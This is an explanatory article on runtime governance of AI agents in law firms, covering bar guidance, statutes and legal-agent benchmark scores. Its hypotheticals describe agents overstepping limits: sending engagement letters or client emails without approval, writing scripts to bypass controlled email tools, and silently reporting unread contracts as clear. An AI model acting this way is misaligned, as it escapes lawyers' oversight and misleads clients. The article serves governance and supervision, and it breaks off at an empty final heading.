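# Runtime governance of AI agents in legal practice

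## What is runtime governance, and what does it govern in a law office?

Runtime governance of AI agents is the set of checks, limits, monitoring and human decisions that an organisation applies to an AI system while it does live work. In a law office, live work means client matters, such as a contract review, a court filing or a letter to the other side. Runtime governance differs from approval before launch, in which a firm tries a product on sample documents, examines its security and agrees terms with the supplier before lawyers use it. That approval covers the product as it was when tested. Agents also need governance while they work, because they choose their own steps on each new task and can change files or send messages along the way.

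### Agents, tools and traces

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools. A *tool* is a function outside the language model that the agent can call, such as one that searches the firm's document system, edits a file or uses an email account. The agent runs in a loop. The language model receives the task and a record of the steps so far, and produces the next step. Ordinary software carries out that step, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer or the loop reaches a limit.

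A lawyer using a chatbot that only answers questions reads each reply and decides what to do with it, and nothing changes in the firm's systems unless the lawyer changes it. Warren, in *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal*, writes that a user of ordinary generative AI goes back and forth with the tool, while an agent needs human input only at set points. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) gives the example of a system that researches a regulation, drafts a document, identifies the pitfalls and revises the draft without step-by-step guidance.

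Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call the resulting sequence an execution path. Each step has a type (a call to the language model, the use of a tool, or a handover to another agent), an input and an output. They have seen paths range from a handful of steps to thousands. A *trace* records what the agent read, called, wrote and handed over along the path. Without a trace, a lawyer can judge the finished memo but may be unable to tell whether the agent opened the current version of the contract or last year's draft.

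Bigger jobs can involve several agents. An *orchestrator* splits a task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts or directs to do part of the task.

### An acquisition with 400 supplier contracts

Suppose a client wants to buy a manufacturer with 400 supplier contracts. Some contain a change-of-control clause, which lets the supplier end the contract, or refuse consent for it to continue, when the manufacturer gets a new owner. The client needs to know which contracts have this clause before signing, because losing an important supplier could change the price or stop the deal.

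An orchestrator divides the 400 contracts among 20 subagents, 20 each. Each subagent reads its share and returns a list of the contracts in which it found the clause. A drafting subagent turns the lists into a report, and an email tool can send the report to the client. The *responsible lawyer* is the licensed lawyer who answers for all the work on the matter.

Thirty of the 400 contracts contain the clause. The system flags 28 of them, misses two, and marks the other 372 contracts as clear. It labels 398 contracts correctly, or 99.5%, but the client cares more about how many of the 30 clauses it found, which is about 93%. A lawyer who checks all 28 flagged contracts will find no mistake, because both mistakes are among the 372 that nobody has a reason to open. A mistake of this kind, where something that should be in the work is missing, is called an *error of omission*.

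The numbers are illustrative and don't measure how well real products perform, but the set-up is realistic. Martina Farkas, head of innovation at the law firm Linklaters in Germany, says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI shakes up big law, threatening the billable hour* (2026) that associates used to go through thousands of contracts page by page in the due diligence for an acquisition, and that the firm no longer works that way.

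### Why approval before launch is not enough

Kaptein and colleagues give five reasons why an organisation cannot settle an agent's behaviour in advance. An agent may take different paths on different runs of the same task, it chooses its tools as it works, and the number of steps varies. Agents also hand work to other agents, so one agent's conduct can create a problem for another. Finally, an agent that can run code may write itself a new tool, such as a script that sends email without using the firm's controlled email tool. Kaptein and colleagues call this last risk emerging, since most agents that companies now use cannot run code so freely.

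The supplier contracts show why the choice of path matters. One contract may have a clause headed "Change of Control". Another may have no such heading, but define "assignment" to include a sale of the company's shares and then forbid assignment without the supplier's consent. A subagent that only searches for the heading will miss that definition, which it might have caught by reading every page. Even if the agent read every page during the firm's trial, the firm does not know whether it will do the same for every contract on a live deal.

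Kaptein and colleagues conclude from this variability that verification at design time is impossible, because there is no single behaviour to verify. The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, a vendor. The conclusion goes a little too far. A firm that runs an agent hundreds of times on contracts with known answers learns before launch roughly how often the agent misses a clause in contracts of that kind. The trial does not show whether any particular run will be correct, or how the agent will perform on other kinds of contract or after the supplier replaces the model.

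Suppliers replace their models, and some lawyers count this as an advantage. Legal Futures' *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (2026), a guest post by three academics, describes how Zack Shapiro, an American acquisitions lawyer, works with Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. Shapiro prefers it to specialist legal products partly because improved versions appear continuously and benefit users at once. By his own account, he uploaded a purchase agreement, its disclosure schedules and a last-minute demand letter at seven in the evening before a closing, and within minutes had an analysis that exposed contradictions in the other side's demands. A new version could well arrive between one such evening and the next, and the lawyer would then be using a different system from the one that was tested, even if the new one is better on average.

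The documents change as well. Walker notes in *Governing agentic AI in legal practice* that a single outdated clause in a firm's bank of precedents can spread errors across dozens of matters if an agent relies on it. This can happen even if the agent has not changed.

Timing also matters, because an agent acts between a lawyer's reviews, whereas a firm that approves a chatbot can count on a lawyer reading each answer before anyone acts on it. Walker gives the example of a wrongly drafted clause. If a model only drafts the clause, a lawyer still sees it before the client does. An agent that makes the same error can also update the contract and email it to the client before the firm has a chance to catch the mistake.

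Some breaches appear only when steps combine. Kaptein and colleagues point out that reading a database is harmless, but reading a database and then sending an external email may leak data. In the acquisition, the subagents must read the supplier contracts, and the email tool must be able to reach people outside the firm. If the agent emails a supplier's confidential price list to the wrong party, it has used only permissions it properly held. A list of permitted tools, drawn up before launch, does not catch this, though it is still useful because an agent with no email tool cannot send email.

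### Output, action, delegation and quality over time

In a law office, runtime governance has four objects, and a control that works for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The output is the work itself, here the report on change-of-control clauses. Someone has to check whether its statements match the contracts and whether anything is missing. Checking the statements is fairly easy, since each of the 28 flags leads to a page that a lawyer can read. Checking for omissions means going back to some or all of the 372 contracts marked clear, or having a different system read them again.

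An action is something the agent does in the firm's systems or in the outside world. An action can be wrong even when the output is perfect, as when the agent sends a flawless report to the seller's counsel. Harvey's *Four Questions to Evaluate Your Firm's Agent Governance* (2026), a post by a company that sells AI software to law firms, lists actions for which a firm might require a lawyer's review: sending communications outside the firm, updating systems of record, finalising documents, and anything else with legal, ethical or business consequences. Harvey says firms can extend the controls they already have for AI assistants. Kaptein and colleagues argue that firms also need rules for judging each proposed action in light of the agent's earlier steps, because instructions in a prompt make a bad action less likely but cannot stop it, and ordinary access permissions do not depend on those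 steps.

In delegation, one agent hands work to another. Suppose a subagent cannot open two of its 20 scanned contracts and returns results for only 18. If the orchestrator treats every contract without a flag as clear, it counts the two unread contracts among the 372 clear ones, and the report gives no sign of the error. Each subagent reported accurately on the contracts it read, and the error arose when the orchestrator combined the results. Kaptein and colleagues describe a related danger in a financial institution, where an adviser's agent reads confidential deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. Neither agent breaks a rule by itself, yet restricted information may end up combined with information from across the barrier. Law firms keep similar barriers between clients whose interests conflict, so the same problem could arise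 there.

Quality over time is how well the system performs across many matters and months. A firm can learn little from two misses in 30 clauses about whether its system is getting worse. If the system misses four in 30 on the next acquisition, the cause may be a new model, a different type of contract, a change to the instructions or chance. The firm can begin to tell these apart only if it has kept comparable records. A real change in performance after launch, rather than a chance variation, is called *drift*.

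The acquisition shows why a firm should keep the four apart. A rule that no email leaves until the responsible lawyer approves it governs the action effectively, but it does not detect that two contracts are missing. The lawyer may read a clear, well-organised report, approve it in good faith and send the client an incomplete list. Under professional rules on supervision, the lawyer is responsible for the mistake, whichever agent made it.

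### How many law offices use agents

RSGI, an advisory firm, found that 68% of the Harvey customers it studied were already deploying Harvey-based AI agents. Harvey's post gives the figure as 68% of law firms and in-house legal teams, but the respondents were all Harvey customers, according to both Legal IT Insider's *RSGI's second Harvey report shows jump in adoption* (2026) and Harvey's page for the full report, *The Accelerating Impact of Legal AI*. Legal IT Insider also reports that Harvey commissioned the research, which RSGI carried out independently between April and June 2026. The survey had 82 respondents, 57 of them law firms and 25 in-house teams, and the whole study, including interviews, reached 87. The 68% is therefore between 55 and 60 organisations, and the 21% of law firms that ran more than 50 agents is about a dozen.

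Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, surveyed more than 1,500 people in law, tax, risk and government across more than two dozen countries. Only 16% of respondents in law firms and 18% in corporate legal departments said their organisation was using agentic AI, compared with 41% and 47% for generative AI. Warren reports that about half of legal respondents said their organisation was planning or considering agents. The newsletter Bad Faith dates the fieldwork to October and November 2025, so these answers are now a year old. The legal part of the survey also leans towards small practices, with 45% of respondents from firms with one to ten lawyers and 19% from firms with 180 or more, according to the NY Daily Record (2026).

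The figure is lower for individual lawyers. In Bloomberg Law's *Agentic AI, the Next Big Thing, Still Unknown to Many Lawyers* (2025), about 5% of more than 750 lawyers said they had used an agent at work (12% of in-house counsel and 4% of those in firms). More than half did not know what AI agents were. This is compatible with the Thomson Reuters result because a firm counts as a user once one of its teams has an agent, even if most of its lawyers have never used it.

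The results of surveys on AI in general also depend on who answers. Curl's *AI is just starting to change the legal profession* cites a Thomson Reuters finding that 28% of law firms were actively using AI and a finding by Clio, a software company, that 79% of legal professionals used it. More recently, Relativity, also a vendor, reported in *Most Legal Professionals Say AI Has Not Yet Changed Hiring* (2026) that 80.5% of legal professionals used AI of any kind. None of these figures measures the use of agents. Estimates for agents range from about one organisation in six in late 2025, a share that is very probably higher by now, to two-thirds among one vendor's customers.

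Many lawyers remain reluctant. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 47% of legal respondents thought that agentic AI should be used for legal work, 22% thought that it should not, and the rest were unsure. Warren reports that the need for careful monitoring and oversight was the second most common reason for hesitation, after a general fear of the unknown. In Bloomberg Law's 2025 survey, nearly 32% would not trust an agent with any task in the coming year. The newest figure is from Bloomberg Law's survey of 1,082 lawyers, published on 10 November 2026. *Var tredje junior jurist rädd att förlora jobbet till AI*, an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid, reports that 76% worry about AI acting wrongly or out of control. That question was about AI in general, so the figure may overstate or understate worry about agents.

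The reluctance depends a good deal on the task. *Integrating AI into legal workflows*, from another vendor, LexisNexis, found that 52% of UK legal professionals were comfortable with agentic tools for work that promotes operational efficiency. In an earlier Thomson Reuters survey, from 2024, on where professionals would draw the ethical line, more than 95% accepted AI for basic administrative tasks, but only 17% of legal professionals were comfortable with AI giving legal advice. One American law firm attorney told Thomson Reuters that prompting a system and reviewing the result was fine, but objected to a machine "potentially acting on my behalf without that very concrete review".

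## What must lawyers supervise under their professional rules?

Lawyers who use AI agents must understand the system, check its work as far as the task requires, and supervise the people who operate it. In the United States, these duties come mainly from rules of professional conduct that regulators wrote for human lawyers and staff. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules, which bind a lawyer only once the lawyer's state adopts a version of them. Statutes and court rules bind lawyers directly. State bars interpret the conduct rules in advisory ethics opinions and practical guidance, and most of what American bars have issued on agents is advice of this kind. A lawyer who ignores it will find it harder to argue that their conduct was reasonable.

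### Competence and supervision

Model Rule 1.1 requires competent representation, meaning the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary" for the matter. In 2012 the ABA amended a comment to the rule so that competence includes understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Each lawyer owes this duty personally, whether a sole practitioner with one AI agent or a partner in a large firm.

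Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require lawyers to supervise other people's work. Under Rule 5.1, partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place so that the firm's lawyers follow the rules, and a lawyer who directly supervises another lawyer has a similar duty towards that person. Rule 5.3 sets parallel duties for supervising nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. Under both rules, a lawyer is responsible for someone else's misconduct only if the lawyer ordered or approved it, or was a manager or supervisor who learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

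Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) gives an example of poor supervision involving an ordinary research tool. Anne, a senior partner, gives the tool to all associates and paralegals with only a short introductory email. Gabe, who is working on a divorce case for her, puts the tool's arguments into a motion without checking them. Anne glances at the motion and files it, and the judge finds that the citations are wrong. Anne failed to train people, set a policy or review Gabe's work properly. If an agent researches and drafts the whole motion, it does much of Gabe's work, and it is less clear whether Anne's duty to supervise Gabe becomes a duty to supervise the agent.

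The responsible lawyer in the acquisition is accountable for the two missed clauses but did not necessarily break a professional rule, because Rule 1.1 requires reasonable preparation rather than a perfect result.

### What bars now ask of lawyers who use agents

The most detailed recent text is the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The bar's trustees approved it in May 2026, after the California Supreme Court directed the bar to consider guidance on agents. Its main principle is that lawyers must put more oversight in place for systems with more autonomy. By that standard, a subagent that reads 20 contracts and returns a list needs lighter supervision than an agent that can also email the result to the client.

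California also expects lawyers to reassess a system periodically, because vendors update their models. It expects the same when lawyers use a system for a new kind of legal task, so a firm that tested its agent on supplier contracts would have to reassess it before using it on leases.

The bar forbids lawyers from letting an AI system file documents, communicate with a court or make representations for them on its own. A lawyer must review and approve every document that goes to a court. An agent may send client information outside the firm only with appropriate safeguards and human review. Lawyers must limit what an agent can open in the firm's email and document systems, because a badly configured agent may disclose one client's information in another client's matter. A junior lawyer must refuse an instruction to use an agent in a way that breaks the rules.

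The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026, guidance 2026-01) recommends, among other things, a documented human review before an agent takes any action on a client matter, a written list of the tasks it may perform autonomously, and regular audits of its activity logs. Read literally, the first recommendation would leave no tasks to put on the list. The bar presumably means actions with outside consequences, such as the emails and filings in its examples. The guidance also reprints Steven Cordero's ten commandments for legal agents, published by the law firm Akerman. Under one of them, an agent may accept prompts only from the attorney. A firm that followed this literally could not run the acquisition, because the orchestrator instructs the 20 subagents.

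Oregon's Formal Opinion 2026-208, *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Oregon State Bar, 2026), is narrower, covering the chatbots and agents that firms use to market themselves and take in new clients, including agents that create further agents. An agent with the goal of winning a client might send an engagement letter without asking the lawyer. In Oregon, a lawyer-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes, so the firm could acquire a client it never meant to represent. The bar calls it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for an agent's autonomous actions. It also suggests that the system automatically notify a responsible lawyer of each conversation for prompt review.

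*Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that a proposed Florida advisory opinion would bar agents from taking depositions, negotiating claims or doing anything else that requires a lawyer's own judgment. The last category is very broad, since even deciding whether a definition of "assignment" works as a change-of-control clause takes legal judgment, and the subagents in the acquisition may do that many times in an afternoon. Unless the final opinion distinguishes a provisional answer from a decision, it could be read as banning much of what firms already use agents for.

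The ethics committee of the Israel Bar sets a different limit, according to Ynet's *אסור לתת לסוכני AI לנהל לכם את התיק*, a news report in Hebrew. Without adequate human supervision and approval, an agent may not make material decisions, give independent legal advice or file pleadings. It may carry out limited, documented and reversible technical actions if a person decided on them beforehand and set clear parameters. A firm can apply this test before deploying an agent. Moving a contract to another folder would usually pass, but emailing the seller's counsel would not, because an email can't be reliably recalled.

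### Is the agent a tool, an assistant or a supplier's service?

The bars agree on most of these precautions but disagree about which rule requires them. California's guidance relies on the duty of competence. It notes in a footnote that this duty requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents", and explains that it generally uses "supervise" in its ordinary sense, without invoking Rules 5.1 to 5.3.

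The Washington State Bar Association bases a similar position on the text of Rule 5.3. In its view, the rule covers human nonlawyers, including vendors, while purely technological assistants fall under the duties of competence and confidentiality, at least until an amendment clarifies the matter. According to Washington's opinion, the ABA changed the rule's title from "Assistants" to "Assistance" in 2012 to make clear that it covers independent contractors as well as employees, though the new wording could suggest that software counts too. Colorado's Supreme Court also addressed AI under competence when it proposed adding new technology, particularly AI, to the comments on its Rule 1.1, according to the state's attorney regulator, OARC (2025).

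The Oregon State Bar's opinion relies on Rule 5.3. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reads the opinion as requiring lawyers to supervise the company that provides the service, without treating the agent itself as an assistant. This reading fits most of the opinion, which tells lawyers to look into a vendor's credentials, security policies and hiring practices. It fits less well with the passage on independent action, where the bar cites Rule 5.3 as the reason for a lawyer to approve what the agent does.

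Alabama goes further and describes AI as "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant", to be supervised much like a paralegal or law clerk. The Florida Bar's governors had earlier asked whether lawyers must supervise generative AI by the standard for nonlawyer assistants, according to CLEAR's *Florida considers guidance for lawyers' use of AI*. In its Opinion 24-1 of January 2024, the bar acknowledged that the rule defines an assistant as a person, but found many of the rule's standards useful as guidance.

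The choice affects who could face discipline, and for what. The acquisition report, for example, counted two unreadable scans as clear. On California's view, a disciplinary body would ask whether the responsible lawyer understood that the system might do this and took reasonable steps to catch it. If the duty is to supervise the provider, the body would ask how the firm chose and monitored that provider. Even excellent references would not reveal what happened to the two scans, and a firm that built its own orchestrator has no outside provider for that part of the system. If the agent counts as an assistant, the firm's managers also need measures for supervising it directly, and the lawyer in charge must instruct it and review its work.

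Comparing an agent with a human assistant can be misleading. Lawyers reasonably check a paralegal less closely after years of good work, but an agent's good record may belong to a model that the supplier has since replaced. An agent may also fail to report that it could not open two files, which a paralegal would probably mention.

California's basis, Rule 1.1, seems the soundest because it does not require anyone to treat software as a person and it applies whether a firm buys an agent or builds one. But the rule applies to individual lawyers, few of whom control the firm's access settings or logs. California partly fills this gap with guidance that managers should, under the supervision rules, set policies on agents and train staff to use them.

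### How much checking does ABA Formal Opinion 512 require?

WashU Law's *Legal Ethics* describes Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, as the ABA's first formal ethics guidance on generative AI. State bars often cite the opinion and sometimes overstate it. The Alabama State Bar, for example, writes that it "states unequivocally" that submitting AI-generated work without independent verification can violate the rules. Under the ABA's more flexible wording, a lawyer may breach Rule 1.1 by relying on output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", and the appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task.

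In an ABA example similar to the acquisition, a lawyer uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer may not need to read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts, comparing them with the summaries and finding the summaries accurate. Less review may also be enough for a tool designed for legal practice, or for a limited task such as generating ideas, particularly if the lawyer's experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it.

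This passage does not excuse lawyers from checking, because the opinion leaves them fully responsible for the work whatever level of review they choose. Nor does it allow them to leave legal advice or the negotiation of a claim to a tool alone. The opinion gives no sample size or acceptable error rate, so the lawyer has to consider what a test could have detected. Suppose the lawyer in the acquisition reads 40 of the 400 contracts, chosen at random, and compares them with the system's results. There is about an 81% chance (360/400 × 359/399) that the sample includes neither of the two contracts with a missed clause, in which case the lawyer would find the system accurate even though it had missed two clauses.

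The ABA was also writing about tools that produce content. A firm that gives an agent an email account needs a separate basis for relying on the agent to use it, because testing the agent's summaries does not show how it will act.

### Would California's proposals require lawyers to audit every step?

California is also trying to address AI in its binding rules of conduct. The first draft, open for comment until 4 May 2026, would have added a comment to Rule 1.1 under which a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. This seemed broad enough that LawSites titled its coverage *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026).

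Stephens (2026) argues in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* that the draft rules do not suit agents. He works for Steno, a company that sells tools to lawyers. An agent makes many decisions before it produces a document, and a lawyer who checks only the document may miss errors in the earlier reasoning. A lawyer who retraces every step has to redo the work, so the agent saves nothing. Stephens expects that firms working in several states would adopt California's standard everywhere, or that lawyers would ignore the rules. One outcome he describes is an exception for agents, under which thorough verification of the final output would be enough.

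His reading of the draft is inconsistent. He first writes that "output" most naturally means the final product, but later that the rule as written suggests an audit of every step. The first reading is more plausible, although a subagent's list of contracts is also an output, and the orchestrator uses it to prepare the client's report. He also worries that a partner could be strictly liable for every decision the software makes, but Rules 5.1 and 5.3 set a standard of reasonable efforts.

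Stephens is right that checking the final document can miss errors made along the way, but this counts against the exception he describes. Verifying every statement in the acquisition report would not reveal the two unread contracts. The lawyer could find them by comparing the number of contracts the firm received with the number the subagents opened, without auditing every step.

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a new version of the wording, which the drafting committee approved on 12 June, three weeks before Stephens' article appeared. A lawyer would have to exercise professional judgment about "all aspects" of the use of technology, including inputs and outputs. The comment's only express duty to verify covers legal authorities that the lawyer cites. Although "all aspects" has no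 obvious limit, this is less demanding than a duty to verify any output, because a lawyer can judge from earlier tests that a particular step needs no separate check.

In his *Supplemental Public Comment*, Morris (2026), a lawyer at Gordon Rees writing in his own capacity, proposes keeping the duty but limiting it. He asks the committee to make review proportionate to risk, replace "all aspects" with a materiality standard, and add a framework for approving agents' actions. These changes would bring the committee's comment closer to the ABA's opinion and let a lawyer spend more time reviewing an email to a client than checking the names of an agent's temporary files.

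The amendments are still proposals. The second comment period closed on 6 August, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists another that runs until 12 January 2027. Until the rules are final, lawyers have the May 2026 guidance, under which they remain responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". This wording is at least as broad as the draft the committee abandoned, so the objection about auditing every step still applies, although the guidance does not have the force of a disciplinary rule.

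### Statutes and rules on court filings

California's legislature moved faster than its bar and passed Senate Bill 574. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026), lawyers who use generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of its outputs and must correct errors in any material they use. The phrase "reasonable steps" allows the kind of testing the ABA describes and is hard to read as a duty to audit everything an agent does.

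Lawyers also "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers' Use Of Generative AI* (2026) notes that the statute defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law". It suggests reading the statute to allow AI to help with research, drafting and document evaluation while lawyers make the legal judgments. In highly automated firms, the decisions a lawyer actually makes at substantive points in the work would then matter more than a formal sign-off at the end.

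The statute is much stricter about citations. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation in it, whatever its origin. Mondaq concludes that this lawyer cannot rely only on someone else's check. If that is right, a subagent that checks citations can help find mistakes, but neither it nor an associate can replace the lawyer's own check. Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) adds that, except in exceptional circumstances, firms share responsibility for breaches of the citation rule by their partners, associates and employees. The statute has no equivalent provision for its other duties on AI. Arnold & Porter also asks how the law applies when a lawyer uses an AI system's review or summary of evidence in a filing.

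Other states are also focusing on filings. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch* explains that a lawyer who signs a pleading in Florida now represents that they have verified the legal authorities in it, including any that AI produced. According to AABANY's *Request for Public Comment from NY Courts on Proposed Rule Changes*, New York's court administrators sought comments on a proposed Part 161 of their rules, which covers the use of generative AI in preparing court documents. A separate New York bill, S2698, which Dechert's *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026) describes as pending, would require an appellant's brief to disclose any use of generative AI in drafting it and to certify that a human had reviewed and verified the content.

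These Florida and New York measures protect courts from false authorities. They would not help the client in the acquisition, because no lawyer files the report on the supplier contracts in court. For such work, New York lawyers have to rely on their general duties and on advice such as the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which links verification of AI-assisted work to the duty of diligence.

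### England and Wales, Singapore and the European Union

Solicitors in England and Wales have similar duties. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct requires them to provide a competent service. Solicitors who supervise others must do so effectively and remain accountable for the work they supervise. In *Ayinde* (2025), a case about false citations, the Divisional Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The court also expected managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures, so responsibility extended beyond the individual lawyer using AI.

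The regulator applied these principles in 2025 when it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The system must get the client's approval before each step and cannot propose case law, and named solicitors remain accountable for its work. Preventing the system from proposing case law removes one source of false citations without relying on someone to check each time, as a duty to verify does.

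Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations in any sector to choose suitable uses and limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data from the start; define the points at which a human must approve an action; apply technical controls throughout the agent's life; and train users. The framework is more practical than most bar opinions, but a law firm has to add requirements specific to its profession, such as confidentiality between clients and duties to the court.

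The EU AI Act contains binding duties that resemble runtime governance. Organisations that use a high-risk system will have to assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it operates and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act's high-risk category for the administration of justice covers only systems that a judicial authority uses, or that someone uses on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case. A law firm that reviews contracts or drafts a brief acts for a client, so its agent normally falls outside this category.

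The category also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A lawyer who sits as an arbitrator and uses an agent to analyse the evidence could therefore fall under the high-risk duties, while the lawyers arguing the case would not. A firm can also fall under another category because of how it runs its own business, for example if it uses AI to screen job applicants.

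## How often do legal agents get the work wrong?

In November 2026, the best model on a public test of legal agents met 96.3% of the individual requirements but produced fully correct work on only 27.1% of the tasks. Such figures matter for supervision because, under the ABA's opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. But these figures come from test files, and there seems to be no comparable public figure for agents on live client matters.

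### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 pass-or-fail criteria, or about 60 per task. The designers divided real matters into jobs that a partner would give an associate. For each task, the agent gets an instruction of about fifty words, a folder of relevant and irrelevant documents, and tools for reading, searching and editing files and running commands. It must produce a finished document, such as a memo.

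One task resembles the acquisition with 400 supplier contracts, but on a smaller scale. A fictional buyer wants a software company for $458 million, and the agent has to find the change-of-control clauses in eight material contracts and other papers, then write a memo for the deal team and the board. The task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that the designers planted in the documents. One criterion is that the memo must say that an exclusive licence becomes non-exclusive after a change of control.

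An agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is materially incomplete, because a missed risk could change the price or come to light after closing. This standard is sensible for a report that a client will rely on without further review, but harsh for a draft that a lawyer will still revise.

Harvey keeps a separate set of 120 tasks private so developers cannot tune their models to the answers. Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the work on each task, and the score is the average of their two pass rates. The leader's score of 27.08% therefore means that it passed an average of 32.5 of the 120 tasks across the two judges.

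### From 7.1% in May to 27.1% in November

On 26 May, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 came first, passing 7.1% of tasks. By 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.08%, according to *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard from the model evaluation company Vals AI. Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open followed with 25% each. The gap between first and second is two and a half tasks, which could easily be chance.

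Part of the rise since May may come from changes to the test. Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet. If they were in 17 different tasks, about one task in seven would have been impossible to pass. Vals AI also changed the software so that a run no longer fails when the model reaches the limit on how much text it can process at once. It reran every model and warns that the new results are not comparable with those from its earlier version.

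Some of the progress is real, because newer models also do better than older ones on the same version of the test. On the November leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passed 7.1% of tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3%.

The Vals AI scores are also not comparable with those from a second version of the test, Harvey LAB-AA, which uses different software and a single model judge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Claude Fable 5 led when LAB-AA launched in July, passing 14.2% of tasks and meeting 93.6% of criteria. Artificial Analysis has since revised LAB-AA too, and its current scores are not directly comparable with those from July. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reports that the company's own legal configuration leads the current LAB-AA with 20.8%. Full credit on that test also requires that the documents support every material claim in the work.

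Scores can differ greatly between versions of the benchmark. Wonder Full passed 23.3% of tasks on the Vals AI board but 13.1% on LAB-AA, according to OpenAI, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on both (16.3% and 15.0%). A firm comparing two products therefore needs scores from the same version.

A reader also needs to know what the score counts. *RRSI* (2026), a paper on improving agent software, uses 160 LAB tasks but reports the share of criteria passed, which is usually higher than the share of tasks in which every criterion is passed. *Recursa* (2026) uses a separate LAB set of 250 tasks, in which the agent must search all the files of a fictional law firm with 266 matters.

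Even a comparable score for a model does not measure the product a firm buys, because the software around the model also affects the results. *Parthenon Law* (2026) presents legal software that runs around an existing model. In the paper's own tests, the software raised the pass rate across criteria by 7.4 to 13.8 percentage points without changing the model.

### Why does 96.3% of criteria mean only 27.1% of tasks?

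A long list of criteria gives an agent many chances to fail. If a task has 60 criteria and the agent has an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all 60 is 0.963^60, or about 10%. At that rate, the leader would have passed about 12 of the 120 tasks, but it passed 32 or 33. This suggests that errors cluster, with several in some drafts and none in others.

The calculation assumes that the private tasks have about as many criteria as the public ones, that every criterion is equally hard and that every task has the same number of criteria. The last assumption is certainly wrong, since *RRSI* gives a range of 20 to 100 criteria a task, and an agent is more likely to get through a short list without a mistake. If the number of criteria were spread evenly over that range, independent errors would leave about 15% of tasks fully correct, which is still well below 27%.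 The July results from Artificial Analysis show the same pattern, with 14.2% of tasks passed, whereas independent errors on 60 criteria would give about 2%.

The way Harvey writes its criteria probably causes some of the clustering. In the software acquisition, each planted issue has four to nine criteria, which cover the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. An agent that overlooks a contract may fail all of them at once. But if every error meant failing all of an issue's criteria, and every task had nine issues, the leader would have passed about 71% of tasks. The actual pass rate is much closer to what independent errors would produce, so many of the faults are probably separate and fairly small.

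### What would a supervising lawyer receive?

The leading model fails about 2.2 of the 60 criteria in each task on average. About 27% of its drafts have no failures, so the others average about three. A lawyer would typically receive a draft with three unmarked errors among 60 points. This is harder to supervise than plainly poor work, which a lawyer would send back. Each draft took the model 29 minutes and cost $10.55, so finding the errors could easily cost more than producing the draft.

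Many of the faults are not false statements. OpenAI writes that Artificial Analysis found an average of 0.03 material hallucinations per assignment in the work of Astra for Law, or about four in 120 assignments. The system missed full credit on about 95 of those assignments, so at least 90 must have fallen short for some other reason, such as a missing issue or a wrong calculation.

Joe Patrice, a lawyer turned journalist, expects agents to make this worse. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), he warns that mistakes happen once a system hides its intermediate steps, and that even careful people will miss things because they took no part in those steps. This is an opinion, but it fits the two unreadable scans in the acquisition, which a lawyer opening the files would have noticed.

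Results also vary by type of work. The 44 models on the Vals AI board passed an average of 30.5% of energy and natural resources tasks, compared with about 12% of all tasks. Such differences may not be reliable, because the 120 tasks are spread over 24 practice areas, or about five for each. Harvey's finding in May that different models led in different groups of practice areas also calls for caution. The best model then passed only about 7% of tasks, so a few lucky passes could have changed the order within a group.

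### Limits of the benchmark

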